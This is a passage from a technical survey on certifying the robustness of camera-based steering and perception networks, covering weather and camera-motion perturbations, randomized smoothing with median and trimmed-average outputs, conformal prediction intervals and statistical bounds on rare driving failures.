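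The certificate would cover a real image directly if it also allowed pixel noise of up to ε on top of each decoded image, with ε at least as large as the reconstruction error. But small autoencoders usually produce blurry reconstructions, so sharp lane edges would probably need an ε too large for a verifier to return useful bounds.

The gap is easier to control when the learned model replaces a known formula. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, trains a small network to imitate the camera manufacturer's blur model because verifiers can't process the original. The network takes four parameters and outputs a 5×5-pixel patch, which engineers can compare with the manufacturer's model over a fine grid. The paper argues that the approximation error is negligible beside the sensor's noise. This makes the substitution plausible, but the proof covers the error only if the verification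 query also allows for noise of that size.

### Fog, blur and camera motion

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025)), simulated fog cut a driving system's success rate from 100% to 54% in the Udacity simulator, and motion blur cut it to 84%. These are test results. A proof about fog would first need a realistic formula, and the uniform haze of Paterson and colleagues is, by their own description, a simplification. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the standard physical model, the haze fraction for an object at distance *d* is

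$$h(d)=1-e^{-\beta d},$$

where β measures the density of the fog. Fog that hides half the light from an object 100 m away hides only 13% at 20 m and 75% at 200 m. Uniform haze of 50% therefore treats the nearest lane markings too harshly and the far end of a bend too gently. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests driving models with physics-based fog and matches its density to visibility, with about 100 m for dense fog. A verifier could use the same formula with β as its only parameter, but it would need the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

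*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) defines image changes without formulas. The user supplies an original image and several altered versions, and the perturbation set contains every blend of them. The certified outputs are numbers giving an object's position and orientation. Blends suit changes in brightness, weather, motion blur and dust on the lens. For example, mixing a clear picture with a hazy one gives what looks like thinner haze. Blends don't suit camera movement, which the work excludes, because blending two views of a lane marking gives two faint markings instead of one marking at an intermediate position. The bounds that Ghalan and colleagues computed for steering networks also rely on blends, so they have the same limit.

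Recent work on camera motion covers continuous outputs, though mostly outside road driving. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) certifies a camera's pose (its position and orientation) from an image of a target, over uncertainty in all six directions of movement and rotation. The paper notes that the camera's geometry can be expressed as a neural network and joined to a controller, so that the controller's output could be certified instead. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, take a similar approach to benchmark control tasks, using a mapping from the system's state to images that a verifier can bound. For robots that act on camera images, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee on how far a shifted camera can change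 the action. None of these papers proves a bound on a car's steering angle in fog or rain.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, Airbus, 2026) searches for worst cases instead of proving bounds. The system it tests finds the corners of a runway in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe varied roll by up to 10° and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original. A standard gradient attack, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whichever direction increases the error, levelled off at a median position error of about 500 m and did worse than random guessing. A global search that divides the parameter range into rectangles passed 1,000 m within two seconds per image. Gradient attacks may therefore greatly underestimate the worst-case error under rotation or contrast changes.

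Theau and Ducoffe also report that, when only roll varied, ten rounds of their search narrowed the region that could contain the worst case by more than 80%. They suggest running exact verifiers on what remains. But the search has no bound on how fast the error can change, so it can't rule out a sharp peak in a region it has set aside. A proof would therefore still require a verifier to cover the whole range.

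## Randomized smoothing for continuous outputs

The verifiers described so far trace a set of images through the network layer by layer, so their bounds loosen as networks get deeper. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and combines its outputs on many noisy copies of an image into one number, such as their average or median. The guarantee comes from the noise, so the method works for a network of any size or design. But the guarantee applies to the combined output, not the original network's output, and it holds only with a stated statistical confidence because the method relies on random samples.

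### How noise limits an attack

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original. If an attacker changes the image by an ℓ2 distance *r*, the cloud moves by *r* too. When *r* is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the distribution of the network's outputs can't change much.

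The exact version of this argument concerns any event, such as "the network outputs less than 8°". If the event has probability *p* on noisy copies of the original image, then on noisy copies of the attacked image its probability lies between

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For *p* = 90% and *r* = σ/2, the limits are 78% and 96%. The extreme cases occur when the event depends only on how far the noise pushes the image along the attacker's direction. Everything then comes down to two bell curves whose centres are *r*/σ standard deviations apart.

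### Why an average is fragile

A limit on probabilities doesn't by itself limit an average. A network could output 0° on almost every noisy copy but a million degrees on one copy in a million, for an average of 1°. If an attacker moves the image by σ in the worst direction, the extreme output can become 87 times as common, which raises the average to 87°. A test with 1,000 noisy copies would almost certainly miss the extreme output and give an average of 0°.

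Limiting the output solves part of the problem. If every output lies between *l* and *u*, and *g* is the average on the original image, then the average on the attacked image is at most

$$l+(u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g-l}{u-l}\right)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the lower bound has a minus sign before *r*/σ. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, explain why this bound is still weak for regression. It uses only the average and the limits, so it is the same whether the noisy outputs all agree or are scattered over the whole range.

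For steering limited to ±25°, with an average of 0° and *r* = σ/2, the bound is ±9.6°. With an average of 20°, the bound runs from 14.1° to 23.1°, less than half as wide. The formula is loosest in the middle of the range, where most steering commands fall.

### Taking the median

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with the median. Let *u* now stand for the Φ(*r*/σ) quantile of the noisy outputs on the original image. For *r* = σ/2 this is the 69th percentile, so 69% of the outputs are at or below *u*. After the attack, the share at or below *u* is at least

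$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi(0)=50\%,$$

which means that the new median can't be above *u*. The same argument from below shows that it can't fall under the Φ(−*r*/σ) quantile, here the 31st percentile. The certified output interval therefore runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile of outputs that the network has already produced.

If the noisy outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2°, the interval for *r* = σ/2 is ±1.0° around the median, compared with ±9.6° for the bounded average. The copy that produced a million degrees has little effect on the median, and the output needs no limits.

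The median also works better than the average when there are two reasonable outputs. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, and the network steers 10° left on 55% of the noisy copies and 10° right on the other 45%. The average is 1° left, almost straight at the obstacle, while the median is 10° left. But an attack of only 0.13σ could switch the median to 10° right, and the certified interval would correctly reflect this by running from 10° left to 10° right.

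In practice, the quantiles have to be estimated from a limited number of runs. The number of outputs that fall below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution, so Chiang and colleagues can sort the outputs and pick one far enough up the list to exceed the true quantile with 99.999% confidence. They used 2,000 copies with σ = 0.25 and *r* = 0.36, which puts the upper quantile at 92.5%. That corresponds to number 1,850 in the sorted list, but the confidence requirement pushes the choice to about number 1,900. With 2,000 copies, no output is far enough up the list to meet the requirement once *r* exceeds about 2.5σ, however well the network performs.

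The experiment tested object detectors, which output the corners of boxes around objects. The score was average precision, which falls with both missed objects and false detections. It dropped from 48.7% for the original detector to about 32% for the smoothed one, and the guaranteed score under attack was only about 4%. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by 1.1%, so the guarantee was probably very loose. Some of the loss comes from having to match up lists of boxes that differ from one noisy copy to the next, a problem steering doesn't have.

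The noise itself also caused much of the drop in the score, because the detector had not been trained on noisy images. Passing each noisy copy through a denoising network before detection raised the score from 9.5% to 32% and the guaranteed score from 0.4% to 4%. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser counts as part of the black box.

### Counting the outputs within a tolerance

RS-Reg, which Rekavandi and colleagues introduced before α-smoothing, uses the radius from the reduction to classification, $R=\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P))$. This radius follows from the limits above. If a share $p_A$ of the noisy runs falls inside the accepted region, then under an attack of size *r* the share inside is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. *R* is the attack size at which this lower bound falls to the acceptance probability *P*.

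This radius applies to a single noisy run of the original network. Such a run takes no more computation than ordinary steering, but if the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 2°, the steering command would jump by about that much from frame to frame, even on an unchanging road.

Averaging several runs reduces the jitter but can make the guarantee worse. Suppose the tolerated range is 4° to 8°, the outputs inside it average 6°, and the network's limits are ±25°. If the outputs outside the range are all −25°, the average drops below 4° once they make up more than 6.5% of the total, whereas the median stays within the range until they make up half.

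Rekavandi and colleagues prove a guarantee for this bounded average when it is taken over many samples. The guarantee requires the accepted outputs to average within a set distance of the original prediction, even on the attacked image. They acknowledge that this requirement "may look strange" and argue that it is reasonable when the accepted region is small and symmetric. But the certificate is supposed to cover unseen images, and an engineer can't measure the average on those.

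### Trimming both ends

α-smoothing, which needs no output limits, sorts the *n* outputs, discards a fraction α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. *FS-IQA* (*FS-IQA* (2025)), which certifies networks that rate image quality, describes the median as significantly more robust to outliers than the trimmed average.

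The worst case is when all the unacceptable outputs lie on the same side, because trimming removes equally many from both ends. If the method drops *m* outputs from each end and at most *m* are unacceptable, every output that remains is acceptable, and so is their average. If each run is acceptable with probability at least *q* under attack, the trimmed average is acceptable with probability at least

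$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{n}{k}(1-q)^k q^{\,n-k}.$$

Rekavandi and colleagues give an example with 50 runs and *q* = 90%. Dropping 15% from each end raises the probability to 94%, and dropping 20% raises it to 99%. With no trimming, the formula guarantees only 0.5%, since all 50 runs would have to be acceptable. Dropping 10%, the expected share of unacceptable outputs, guarantees only 62%, less than the 90% for a single run, because more than five outputs are unacceptable about four times in ten.

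To get a radius, the method finds the smallest *q* for which the sum reaches *P*, then substitutes *q* for *P* in the RS-Reg formula. With ten runs, four dropped from each end and *P* = 80%, a single run has to be acceptable only 67% of the time (*q* = 67%). If $p_A$ is 90%, the radius grows from 0.44σ to 0.83σ.

### The camera-localization experiment

Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on DSAC\*, a system that works out a camera's location from a picture it took. They used pictures of three places in Cambridge.

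| Scene | Images | Noise σ | Tolerance | Acceptance probability *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 0.05 | 5 m | 80% |
| King's College | 343 | 0.08 | 1 m | 80% |
| St Mary Church | 530 | 0.10 | 5 m | 90% |

Rekavandi and colleagues used α = 0.35 in every scene, ran the network 100 times per image to estimate $p_A$, and averaged ten runs for each output after trimming. The certified median error fell at every perturbation size. RS-Reg's plain average had produced almost the same result at Great Court, but only with a wider accepted region for the smoothed output than for the original network. Some images received no certificate or a negligible one, which the researchers attribute to poor lighting, awkward viewpoints and blocked views. The steering verifiers also gave their widest intervals in poor light, so the same road images may be hard to certify with either approach.

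The estimate of $p_A$ has a confidence level of only 75%, which is weak for a safety argument because up to one certificate in four could rest on an estimate that is too high. Raising the confidence would shrink the radii. With the Great Court settings, 100 runs give the largest possible radius when they all land inside the tolerance. At 75% confidence, that result supports a $p_A$ of 98.6% and a radius of 0.088. At 99.9% confidence, it supports a $p_A$ of only 93.3%, and the radius falls to 0.053.

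Even if the estimate of $p_A$ is correct, an acceptance probability of *P* = 80% allows the smoothed output to fall outside the tolerance up to one time in five under attack. At 30 camera frames per second, that would be up to six bad outputs per second on average. More runs per frame would help if single runs are usually acceptable, because the trimmed average then becomes more reliable as *n* grows.

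### Using the spread and slope of the outputs

Zhang and Frank return to the plain average but measure how much the noisy outputs vary. They find the worst network consistent with the measurements by using the calculus of variations, which optimises over whole functions. A shorter derivation gives the same basic bound. Let *L* be the ratio between the density of the attacked cloud and that of the original cloud at a given noisy image. The change in the average is then

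$$g(x')-g(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-g(x))(L-1)\bigr],$$

where the expectation is over noisy copies of the original image. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of *f* times the standard deviation of *L*. If *C* is the variance of the network's outputs, then

$$|g(x')-g(x)|\le\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance ε and solving for *r* gives the certified radius

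$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{C}\right)}.$$

For σ = 0.25, a tolerance ε of 5° and a variance *C* of 4 (a standard deviation of 2°), ε²/*C* is 6.25. The natural logarithm of 1 + 6.25 is 1.98, and its square root is 1.41, so *R* = 0.25 × 1.41, or about 0.35.

If the outputs were normally distributed, median smoothing could in theory guarantee the same tolerance out to 0.625. The variance formula gives a smaller value because it must hold for every distribution with that variance, including long-tailed ones.

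Measuring the slope of the smoothed function recovers some of this loss. If the average changes by *G* degrees per unit of ℓ2 distance in its steepest direction, the largest possible change is

$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2}-1-\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}}+rG.$$

The formula splits the variance into two parts. One part, σ²*G*², comes from a steady slope, which can contribute at most *rG* to the change. Only the remaining variance can come from a sudden jump. In the example, the slope can't exceed 8. At 8, the network's output is linear over the noisy images, no variance remains and the radius is 0.625. With a slope of zero the radius is 0.375, and for some slopes in between the gain almost disappears.

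The full method also uses the average itself and known limits on the output. Zhang and Frank tested it on the 100 rotated digits described earlier and on 100 photographs of faces, from which the network estimates age.

| Mean certified radius | Digit rotation, tolerance 10° | Age, tolerance 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Average, variance and output limits | 0.090 | 1.651 |
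| The same plus slope | 0.210 | 2.152 |

For digits, the new method beats α-smoothing only because it uses the slope, and it gave the larger radius on 94 of the 100 images. For faces, it gave the larger radius on 76 images, and α-smoothing failed to certify 59.

The comparison is not quite equivalent, because Zhang and Frank set both methods to a "success probability" of 90%, which is the acceptance probability *P* for α-smoothing but the statistical confidence for their own method. They also chose the noise level by mean radius, which favours heavy noise. For faces, this led to σ = 0.75, the highest level tested, for all the methods, even though accuracy gets worse as σ rises. The digit result is less open to this objection, because 95 of the 100 smoothed predictions were both certified at a radius of 0.15 and within 10° of the true angle.

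### From total change to change per pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 radius, while the steering results from the layer-by-layer verifiers use ℓ∞. If all *d* values in an image change by *e*, the ℓ2 distance is *e*√*d*, so an ℓ2 radius *R* guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

(For other ℓp norms with *p* above 2, Rekavandi and colleagues divide the radius by *d*^(1/2 − 1/*p*).) For the 39,600 values of a DAVE-2 image, √*d* is 199, so the example's radius of 0.35 covers a change of only about 0.0018 per value, or 0.45/255. That is less than half a brightness level, whereas PRIMA and GPUPoly produced intervals for changes of one and two full levels.

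Adding more noise doesn't easily close the gap. To cover 2/255 with the same tolerance and variance, σ would have to be 1.1, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Even σ = 0.25 equals a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels. A lane marking 10 levels brighter than the asphalt at dusk would be hard to find in such an image, although the network can average over many pixels. The problem gets worse at higher resolution because *d* is larger. Zhang and Frank cite theoretical work suggesting that smoothing may be fundamentally unable to give useful ℓ∞ guarantees for natural images.

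The test images in their experiments are smaller, so converting the ℓ2 radius to a per-pixel bound shrinks it less. A digit has 784 pixels, so the mean ℓ2 radius of 0.210 corresponds to 1.9/255 per pixel. On a DAVE-2 image, the same radius would correspond to 0.27/255.

However, converting to ℓ∞ understates the certificate's value for some purposes. A radius of 0.35 covers a one-level change to any 8,000 of the 39,600 values, about a fifth of the image. It also covers nearly every frame with random sensor noise of standard deviation 0.4 levels, because such frames lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.31 from the clean image. The 2/255 box contains nearly 98% of these frames, as calculated earlier. The smoothing certificate therefore covers this noise slightly better than the box does, although it is much weaker against a coordinated change to every pixel.

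### What the confidence level covers

A sound layer-by-layer verifier gives a bound that is certain apart from rounding errors, but a smoothing certificate can be false because the random sample was unlucky. Zhang and Frank checked how often this happened by attacking 100 smoothed digit predictions at σ = 0.5, with certificates at 95% confidence. On average, breaking the tolerance took a perturbation 3.4 times as large as the certified radius. This average excludes 18 digits for which the attack failed even at the largest size tried, so the typical gap is wider. Some of the gap may reflect a weak attack.

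For two digits, the attack succeeded well inside the certified radius, at 39% of that radius in one case and 65% in the other. Two failures in 100 are compatible with 95% confidence, but the attack may have missed other false certificates.

The stated confidence is approximate because Zhang and Frank estimate the variance and slope with formulas that become exact only as the number of samples grows. They acknowledge that strict validity isn't guaranteed for a finite sample. They also treat the measured average as exact. For one digit, they found that radii from 10,000 samples were within 5% of the value from a much larger sample. That is reassuring for well-behaved outputs, but all 10,000 samples could still miss a rare extreme output. Known limits on the output reduce the error this can cause. The median's confidence level doesn't have this weakness, because the number of sampled outputs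 below a given value follows a binomial distribution exactly for any network.

The required confidence depends on how many certificates the system issues. A car that certified every frame at 30 frames a second would issue 108,000 certificates an hour. A confidence of 99.999% per certificate would allow about one false certificate an hour, and 90% would allow 10,800. A false certificate causes harm only if a damaging perturbation also occurs on that frame, but an attacker who knows the system could look for such frames. For a fixed test set of 100 images, 99.999% confidence leaves at most a 0.1% chance that one or more certificates are false.

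### Running the smoothed network in a car

The guarantee applies only if the car steers with the smoothed output. *Position* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers, where smoothing builds a new classifier and certifies that one rather than the original. If an engineer certifies a smoothed DAVE-2 but installs the ordinary network to save time, the certificate does not cover the car's steering.

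A car that uses smoothing can't compute the exact average or median, because that would take infinitely many noisy copies of the input. The certificates for median smoothing and for Zhang and Frank's method apply to those exact values. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 2° and the car averages 100 of them, the result is typically off by 0.2°, and a safety argument has to add this error to the tolerance. The guarantee for α-smoothing already includes the sampling error because its formula contains the number of runs, which helps a controller that can run the network only a few times.

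Chiang and colleagues note that 2,000 copies multiply the computation for each evaluation by 2,000. At 30 frames a second, a car would need 60,000 network runs every second. For a network with 27 million connections, like the full-size DAVE network that Müller and colleagues verified, that is about 1.6 trillion multiplications a second. A modern graphics processor can do this in principle, but each batch has to finish before the next frame arrives, and the processor also has to run the car's other software. For a driving model with billions of parameters, 2,000 runs per frame would be infeasible.

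A car could save computation by separating the steering output from the certificate. It might take the median output over 50 noisy copies of each frame while driving, and the engineers could compute certificates beforehand on recorded frames, using 10,000 copies each. But those certificates would apply only around the recorded frames. The car's own computer has to certify the current frame, and Zhang and Frank's method is far too slow for that. Using fewer samples is faster but weakens the guarantee. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) warns that, for classifiers, cutting the number of samples equally for every image shrinks the certified radii by unpredictable amounts.

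### From digits and faces to driving

The certificates closest to driving are for programs that predict where people will move next. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) adapts mean and median smoothing to this task and produces guaranteed bounds around the predicted path. The paper notes that mean smoothing is difficult to apply to positions because it requires a maximum value and positions have no natural one. Steering angles have a natural maximum, so they avoid this difficulty.

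*TrajRS* (2026) gives a certified radius for pedestrian predictions. A predictor can propose several paths, so the paper defines robustness separately for all the paths and for the best one. A driving model that generates trajectories from random noise would need a similar choice of definition.

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) averages the noisy predictions of two established models and measures their robustness to attack. The study tests smoothing as a defence but doesn't certify a bound.

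These results don't transfer directly to camera-based steering. A trajectory predictor that reads a person's last eight positions has 16 input numbers, so converting its ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ means dividing by 4, rather than by 199 as for the camera image. Noise of a few centimetres on a position also degrades the input less than noise of 64 brightness levels degrades a road image.

There seems to be no published smoothing certificate for a network that maps camera images to steering angles, so the variance of 4 in the worked example is an assumption. The radius depends heavily on it. If noise with σ = 0.25 made the steering output vary by 10° instead of 2°, the radius for a tolerance of 5° would fall from 0.35 to 0.12, or 0.15/255 per pixel. Measuring the real variance would take only a few thousand runs per frame on an existing network, ideally one trained on noisy images. The same runs would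 also show how much smoothing reduces steering accuracy.

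## Statistical bounds on how often large errors occur

Every certificate described so far starts from a particular image. PRIMA's worst-case certified MAE of 17.05° covers all images within 2/255 of 99 recorded frames, but the next frame from a car's camera will almost certainly fall outside that range for all 99. The size of the errors on new frames and how often they exceed a limit depend on the road as well as the network, so a proof about the network alone can't establish either. The usual approach is to treat the test frames as a random sample of future driving and calculate how unrepresentative that sample could be.

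### The sampling error of a certified average

Suppose for now that the 99 frames are independent random draws from the driving the car will do. If no error can exceed *B*, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with confidence 1 − α,

$$\text{true average}\le\text{sample average}+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

According to *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the Udacity steering angles run from −25° to 25°. If an engineer clips the network's output to the same range, no error can exceed 50°. For 95% confidence, the added term is 50° × √(3.00/198), or about 6.2°, which raises the 17.05° measured on the sample to a bound of about 23.2° for new frames. The bound holds even if an attacker picks the worst permitted noise for each new frame, because the verifier already accounts for that noise.

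The number of frames can matter more than the quality of the verifier. PRIMA takes about six and a half hours to process 99 frames at 2/255. In that time GPUPoly could process roughly 9,800 frames, which would shrink the added term to 0.6°. If GPUPoly's average stayed at 18.35°, its bound for new frames would be about 19.0°, compared with PRIMA's 23.2°.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for the most spread-out errors possible, with some frames at 0° and the rest at 50°. If the certified errors had a standard deviation of 10°, the usual bell-curve approximation would add only 1.7°. But that approximation can fail when a few frames have very large errors, which are the errors a safety engineer worries about.

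### Frames from the same drive

The 99 frames are not independent. Müller and colleagues took every twentieth frame of a single drive. At 20 frames a second, that would be one frame per second for a little over a minute and a half. A bend or a stretch of shade lasts several seconds, so a large error in one frame makes a large error in the next more likely. In *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (2021), Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues acknowledge that their steering data, from a short recorded drive, violate the independence assumption.

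A rough correction assumes that successive errors have correlation ρ and that the correlation decays geometrically with the number of frames between them. Then *n* frames are equivalent to about *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 99 frames are equivalent to about 33, and the added term grows from 6.2° to nearly 11°.

Even this is optimistic, since all the frames share one road, one camera and one day's weather. Verifying all 1,974 frames would describe that drive more precisely without showing how different another drive might be. It is safer to average the certified errors within each drive and apply the inequality to those averages, so that the sample size is the number of drives. Reducing the added term to 6.2° would then take 99 separate drives.

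### Conformal prediction

An average doesn't show how often errors are large. Conformal prediction finds a limit that the next error has a chosen probability of staying within. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) applies this method to cruise control, where neural networks estimate the car's situation from camera images.

For steering, a developer would run the finished network on *n* calibration frames that were not in its training data and compute the absolute error on each. After sorting the errors from smallest to largest, the developer takes number

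$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 frames and a target of 95%, *k* is 950. If the 950th error is 12° and the network predicts 6° on a new frame, the interval runs from −6° to 18°.

If the new frame is like the calibration frames, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first 950 places 95% of the time. Because this reasoning uses only ranks, it does not depend on how the network works or how the errors are distributed.

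A conformal interval is meant to contain the recorded human steering angle, whereas a certified output interval contains the outputs the network can produce on altered images. The conformal interval accounts for the network's ordinary inaccuracy but not for attacks. A network that always outputs 0° would also get a valid conformal interval, but the interval would not be useful.

At 30 frames a second, 95% coverage also allows an average of 1.5 misses per second, and the misses may cluster. For example, if one frame in ten shows a sharp bend and the interval misses on half of those frames, overall coverage can still be 95%.

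One remedy is to train the network to predict a lower and an upper limit for each input, then widen both by a conformal correction. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) uses this method to predict a vehicle's largest sideways deviation. The interval can then be wider in bends, though the 95% coverage is still an average over all inputs. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) treats the upper and lower errors separately, because a symmetric interval can be unnecessarily wide on one side. Separate treatment would suit steering, where errors to the left and right create different hazards.

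### Luck in the calibration set

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) gives the formula for how coverage varies from one set to another. For 999 errors and a 95% target, coverage follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Most calibration sets would therefore give true coverage between about 93.6% and 96.3%, and nearly half would give less than 95%.

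Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how often calibrated error bounds hold on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They predicted where road users would be six seconds later by assuming constant speed and direction. They then used a calibration set of 1,000 prediction errors to size a circle around each predicted position, aiming for the circle to contain the true position 90% of the time. Over 1,000 repetitions, average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55.4% of the calibration sets produced circles that reached 90%.

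Taking a slightly larger error from the sorted list fixes this. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) raises the required percentage by √(ln(1/β)/(2*N*)), where *N* is the number of calibration errors and 1 − β is the desired confidence. In the steering example, 95% confidence then requires the 988th error instead of the 950th. An exact calculation from the Beta distribution shows that the 961st is enough. In the nuScenes test, the exact correction increased the circle's radius from 24.0 m to 24.8 m, and 89.0% of calibration sets then reached the target, close to the intended 90%.

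The circles are still far wider than a traffic lane. Accurate coverage shows that the stated uncertainty is correct, but the prediction may be too imprecise to use for driving.

### When the road changes

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration errors and the new error must be equally likely. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this requirement. Calibrating in summer and driving in winter violates it, as does moving the camera or updating the network after calibration. Letting the network steer can also violate it, because the network's errors change which images come next.

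How much a change matters depends on whether it affects the errors. Long and colleagues found that moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the 90th-percentile error (23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other). But when they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones, coverage fell from about 90% to 66.9%. Larger circles, with radii of 30 to 37 m, restored the coverage, but the developer has to specify in advance how large the shift might be to calculate them.

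Image noise also reduces coverage. In the same study, an image classifier calibrated on clean pictures for 90% coverage achieved 87% under mild Gaussian noise and 50% under the strongest noise tested.

Weather also had a large effect in an earlier steering experiment. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran modified PilotNet networks through a roundabout in the CARLA simulator and estimated how often the car stayed within safe boundaries. Their formula for the number of runs,

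$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma},$$

gives 738 runs for an error of at most θ = 0.05 with 95% confidence (γ = 0.05). One network's estimated safety was 0.87 before they counted rain and 0.58 afterwards. If a third of the final runs were in rain and every one of those failed, that would account for the whole drop. Extra runs in dry weather would have made the 0.87 more precise without revealing the problem.

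Some methods adjust the error limit during use. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* describes one that re-estimates it as new errors arrive. A program that predicts other cars' movements can measure its error within seconds by observing where they go. This kind of correction is hard to apply to a steering network, because a driverless car has no human steering angle to compare with the network's output.

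Correlation over time needs separate treatment. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) mentions the simple option of dividing the permitted failure probability among the time steps. Covering all 30 frames in a second with 95% probability this way would require 99.83% coverage for each frame, and the developer would need at least 599 calibration errors to get any finite limit.

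In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) avoid the problem by treating each driving session as one unit. Their score is the amount by which a planner overestimates the gap between its chosen path and other road users. If they evaluate several moments in a session, they keep only the worst score. They calibrated on 150 sessions from the nuPlan dataset and tested on another 150, with one moment from each.

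For a 90% target, Chang and Ahmed had to subtract 1.43 m from the gap estimated with the basic prediction, and the resulting lower limits held in 93.3% of test sessions. A more cautious prediction, based on the worst of several sampled futures, needed a correction of only 0.03 m, and its limits held in 96.0–96.7% of sessions. When they calibrated each city separately, the basic correction ranged from 0.15 m in Pittsburgh to 2.70 m in Singapore, but they had only 50 sessions per city. They claim no guarantee for a car that keeps replanning in response to its own movements.

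*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports coverage that closely matches the 95% target on recorded highway data after conformal calibration. Such results are a good check on the calculation, but they come from data that resemble the calibration set.

### Bounding rare failures

Safety targets usually concern failures far rarer than one in twenty. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

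$$p\le\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. If none of 99 independent frames had a certified error above the tolerance, the true share of such frames would be at most about 3%. Hoeffding's inequality would give 12%, so the exact calculation is much better for rare events.

The 3/*n* bound requires test frames that have not influenced the network. If the developer finds a failure, retrains the network and runs the same frames again, a run with no failures no longer supports the bound.

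Testing is an impractical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. Showing that failures occur less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 340 years, and neither the software nor the driving conditions could change during that time.

### *Bounding the Black Box*

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using statistical tests to certify AI systems for regulators. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and define the input changes the tests must cover. The developer would then run two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's internals.

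RoMA makes random changes to an image and records the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong label each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate the probability of a failure. gRoMA averages the results over many images from one category and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. A version for steering networks could measure the deviation in steering angle instead of confidence. It would estimate how often random changes cause a large deviation, but not whether an attacker could find one.

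Levy and Perl's case study is an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. They set a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, borrowed from aviation, and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They describe how the tests would proceed but report no measured failure rate. They call the study a proof of concept and say that full validation would require certifying a real deployed system, comparing the result with an independently set regulatory threshold, and repeating the certification across software updates.

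The target appears to be out of reach for the procedure as described. Even if every image had a score of zero, a Hoeffding margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but a direct count with no failures would still need 4.6 billion trials. The units also differ, because the tools estimate a probability per altered image and the target is per hour. An hour at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images.

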